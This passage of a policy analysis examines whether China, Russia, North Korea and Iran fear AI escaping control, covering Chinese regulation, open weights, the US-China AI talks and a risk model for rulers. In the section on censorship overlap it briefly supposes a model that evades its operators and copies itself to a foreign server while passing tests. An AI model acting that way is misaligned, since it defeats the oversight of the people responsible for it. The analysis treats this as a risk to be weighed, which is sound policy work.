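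China's binding rules on AI mainly cover what public services may say, rather than the risk of losing control of a model. A company that offers an AI service to the Chinese public must first pass a government security review and register the service. Under regulations from 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state. The regulations do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses AI without offering it to the public, so a model used only inside a ministry is exempt. A company faces the review only when it is ready to launch, and a dangerous model could already have escaped during training.

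China may pass more AI laws. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. The Party can also act without a law, by summoning a company's founder and telling him to stop. Xi's treatment of the big technology companies after 2020 gives founders good reason to obey. Weak rules therefore show that Beijing has not restricted itself by law, but they are poor evidence of what it would do in an emergency.

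### What China does

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of users in the main sectors by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers the kind of agents that the regulators warned about nine months after it was published. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China had used AI products, according to Chen.

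The Party has long-standing reasons to want this. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places China's approach to AI in a longer history of leaders treating science as a main way to develop the country and build the state. Economic growth is also one of the Party's chief claims to rule, so in the earlier model, giving up an AI system that supports growth would lower *s*, the rulers' chance of staying in power without it.

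China's leading companies have released many of their best models as open weights, and the state is proud of it. *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* ("The world urgently needs to improve AI governance faster"; 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, praises DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for making AI cheap enough for developing countries. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, where use of Chinese models has overtaken use of American ones since February. Martin cites analysts who see open weights partly as a way for China to spread its technology and influence technical standards abroad.

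Open weights are hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control, because nobody can recall them once released. But they are also hard to reconcile with a fear of critics at home, because anyone with some skill and a few good computers can retrain an open-weight model to discuss subjects the censors forbid. Beijing presumably thinks today's models are too weak to do the regime serious harm either way, or that the gains in trade and influence are worth the risk.

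Some people in Chinese industry hold the first view. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the type of risk that American companies are debating. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that he thought Chinese developers might need to speed up. If Chinese AI is not yet that advanced, we can learn little from China's conduct so far about what the government would do with a system it considered dangerous. Xu's reasoning also works against restraint, because he treats the absence of the danger as a sign that China is behind, and catching up would bring the danger sooner. The lagging state in Roussel and colleagues' model has the same incentive to catch up.

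Chinese companies are now working towards AI that improves itself, the capability that worries safety researchers most. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AI as capable as humans but have not yet thought much about AI far beyond them. Zhipu has only stated a goal, and "self-training" may mean something modest. Still, it announced the goal at about the time *Qiushi* was warning of an intelligence explosion, and the government does not appear to have objected.

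The armed forces have their own reasons to hurry. In April Chen wrote that the American and Israeli war with Iran had shown how deeply AI could change warfare, from sorting intelligence to choosing targets. He wanted the security services to anticipate threats and shape events instead of reacting to them. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, concluded that the war was making Beijing more impatient to use AI militarily. In September Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Chen and Sun can both be sincere, since China would prefer that no country raced but does not want to be the only one to hold back.

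Secret programmes would be better evidence than speeches, but little about them is public. According to Martin, leaked technical documents appear to describe a state-backed platform that Chinese hackers use to rehearse attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and that may also help train AI for such attacks. The Chinese government routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks.

The strongest evidence would be a case in which Chinese authorities delayed or withdrew a valuable system because they feared they could not control it. The case of OpenClaw, an AI agent that became hugely popular in China early in 2026, comes closest. It can carry out complicated tasks on a user's computer by itself, but 张 writes that the limits on what it could do were unclear and that it exposed sensitive information. In March the authorities reportedly told state agencies and banks not to install it on office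 computers, while some local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built products with it.

The authorities showed restraint here, but they seem to have worried mainly about leaks. They gave up very little, because their staff could do the same work in other ways.

### Which danger does Beijing fear?

Chinese officials describe three dangers that call for different policies.

| Danger to the Party | What would reduce it | What China has done |
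|---|---|---|
| Citizens and critics use AI against it | Censorship, registration, surveillance | Made security review and registration compulsory |
| Foreign governments use AI against it | Stronger Chinese AI, Chinese chips, better cyber defences | Promoted its own models and chips |
| AI escapes control | Slower development, tests before internal use, limits on agents, agreements with rivals | Issued guidance and begun talks with the United States |

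Beijing has acted most firmly on the first two, and both give it reasons to want more AI. The police need AI to find AI-written rumours, and a country under attack from American models needs its own models to defend itself. Chen expects cybersecurity to become a contest of "AI versus AI".

In the earlier model, fear of foreign AI makes a ruler accept more risk from his own. The secure ruler accepts about a 4 per cent risk of losing control, but this rises to about 9 per cent if he comes to believe that hostile AI would cut his chance of staying in power from 95 to 90 per cent unless he had the system too. A warning like Chen's could therefore weaken restraint more than one like *Qiushi*'s strengthens it.

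A regime may agree that AI could escape control and still distrust foreigners who tell it to slow down. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of global governance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Many in China saw the proposal as another attempt to keep them behind, like the American restrictions on chips. The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, called it a Cold War tactic.

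The fear of AI that breaks political limits overlaps with the fear of AI that escapes human control. The Chinese Communist Party demands obedience from everyone, so it has reason to dislike a machine that ignores instructions, and a model that evaded its operators might also evade the censors. Chinese companies could learn something about controlling AI from their work to keep chatbots within political limits, but that work could also give officials false confidence. A chatbot that passes a test by never mentioning the Tiananmen Square massacre to users might still copy itself to a foreign server when it runs as an agent.

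Elon Musk thought Chinese leaders had taken his warning about superintelligence seriously, while Mike Gallagher expected them to use AI as a tool of control. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both views. Chinese officials now write about the danger Musk described, but they have put more effort into using AI for control.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to work faster on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also started a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the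 technology "super intelligence". The US government now uses that term for ordinary AI too, so it doesn't show that the leaders discussed AI far beyond human ability.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two sides' accounts of that meeting overlap only in part.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said both leaders believed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

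According to China's official account in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. A fuller version in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. It does not mention guardrails or an agreement about weapons either.

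The gap has several possible explanations. Official Chinese accounts are short and leave a lot out. Xi may have agreed only to a general principle that Bessent then presented as an achievement, or the Chinese side may not have wanted to publish a promise binding its army. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described is broader, covering all major military operations, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

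Even if both sides meant the promise, they could easily keep it without giving humans real control. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is technically involved. The promise also addresses a narrower problem than loss of control. Requiring a human to approve missile launches can prevent an AI from starting a war by mistake, which both leaders have strong reason to want, but it cannot prevent an AI system from escaping from a laboratory.

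If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, the talks could still help them out of it. A working incident channel would let each government warn the other about an escaped model and learn something about how seriously the other took such incidents. But in the same interview Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Chinese leaders could have seen evidence both that Washington wanted safety and that it wanted to win. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

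The American government has not been noticeably more cautious than the Chinese one. Ten days before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of September he signed an order telling federal agencies to use the new name for AI and to define it within 60 days. On the same day, leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

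The American and Chinese governments both warn of the danger to some degree, rely heavily on voluntary measures and try to stay ahead of each other. Their reasoning is similar too. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often hears Americans argue that their country cannot slow down because China never will, while admitting that they are not experts on China. The clearest difference is that the heads of the leading American AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown, while their Chinese counterparts, Puel observes, have kept quiet.

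### Russia, North Korea and Iran

In his best-known remark about AI, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in it will rule the world, adding that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. In 2023 he complained that Western AI models ignored Russian culture and said Russia needed its own. In both remarks, he treated AI as something another country might control, and that fear leads governments to build more of it.

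One exception in Russian policy is a national code of AI ethics, signed by large Russian companies in October 2021, which includes a passage on AI that improves itself. The code encourages developers to share what they learn about how someone might create "strong" AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, and to prevent the threats it could bring. It also says the state should control how people use such AI. The code is voluntary, and it is hard to tell whether anyone near Putin has thought about that passage since. Its drafters did understand the danger, but state control over the use of strong AI helps only if the state can control the AI itself.

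Russia has used AI mostly in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that one Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets. Russia has a practical reason to allow this, because Ukrainian forces jam the radio links that human pilots need to steer drones. An army facing such jamming may give up human control even if its leaders would rather keep it. A drone like this poses little risk to the Kremlin because it has a short range and cannot copy itself.

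In March 2025 North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and wanted unmanned weapons and AI to have top priority in modernising the army. The same year, Anthropic found that North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign technology companies under false names, and sending their pay home. This is a safe way for a dictator to use advanced AI, because the model runs on American computers and Americans would face the danger first if it escaped.

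At the United Nations in December 2024, 166 countries voted for new consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The vote shows that Russia and North Korea do not want other countries to limit their weapons. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would limit dangerous AI on their own, since a government can refuse a treaty and still be careful.

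Iran's leaders have linked AI controls to their experience with nuclear inspections. In August 2024 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told the new government that Iran had to master AI's underlying technology, not just use it. Otherwise, he warned, powerful countries might one day set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and make others ask permission to advance. He expected such controls to be a trick to keep Iran weak, much as Chinese officials regard calls for a slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, hope that fear of superintelligence would make leaders want an international ban.

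Of these governments, Iran's most resembles the embattled ruler in the model. In 2026 it faced mass protests and then a war with the United States and Israel. It has no AI of its own that approaches the best American or Chinese systems, but it can download Chinese open-weight models, and it already uses AI to watch its citizens. Its rulers have the strongest motive to gamble on a more powerful system if they can get one. Outsiders know very little about who in Tehran would judge whether such a system was safe.
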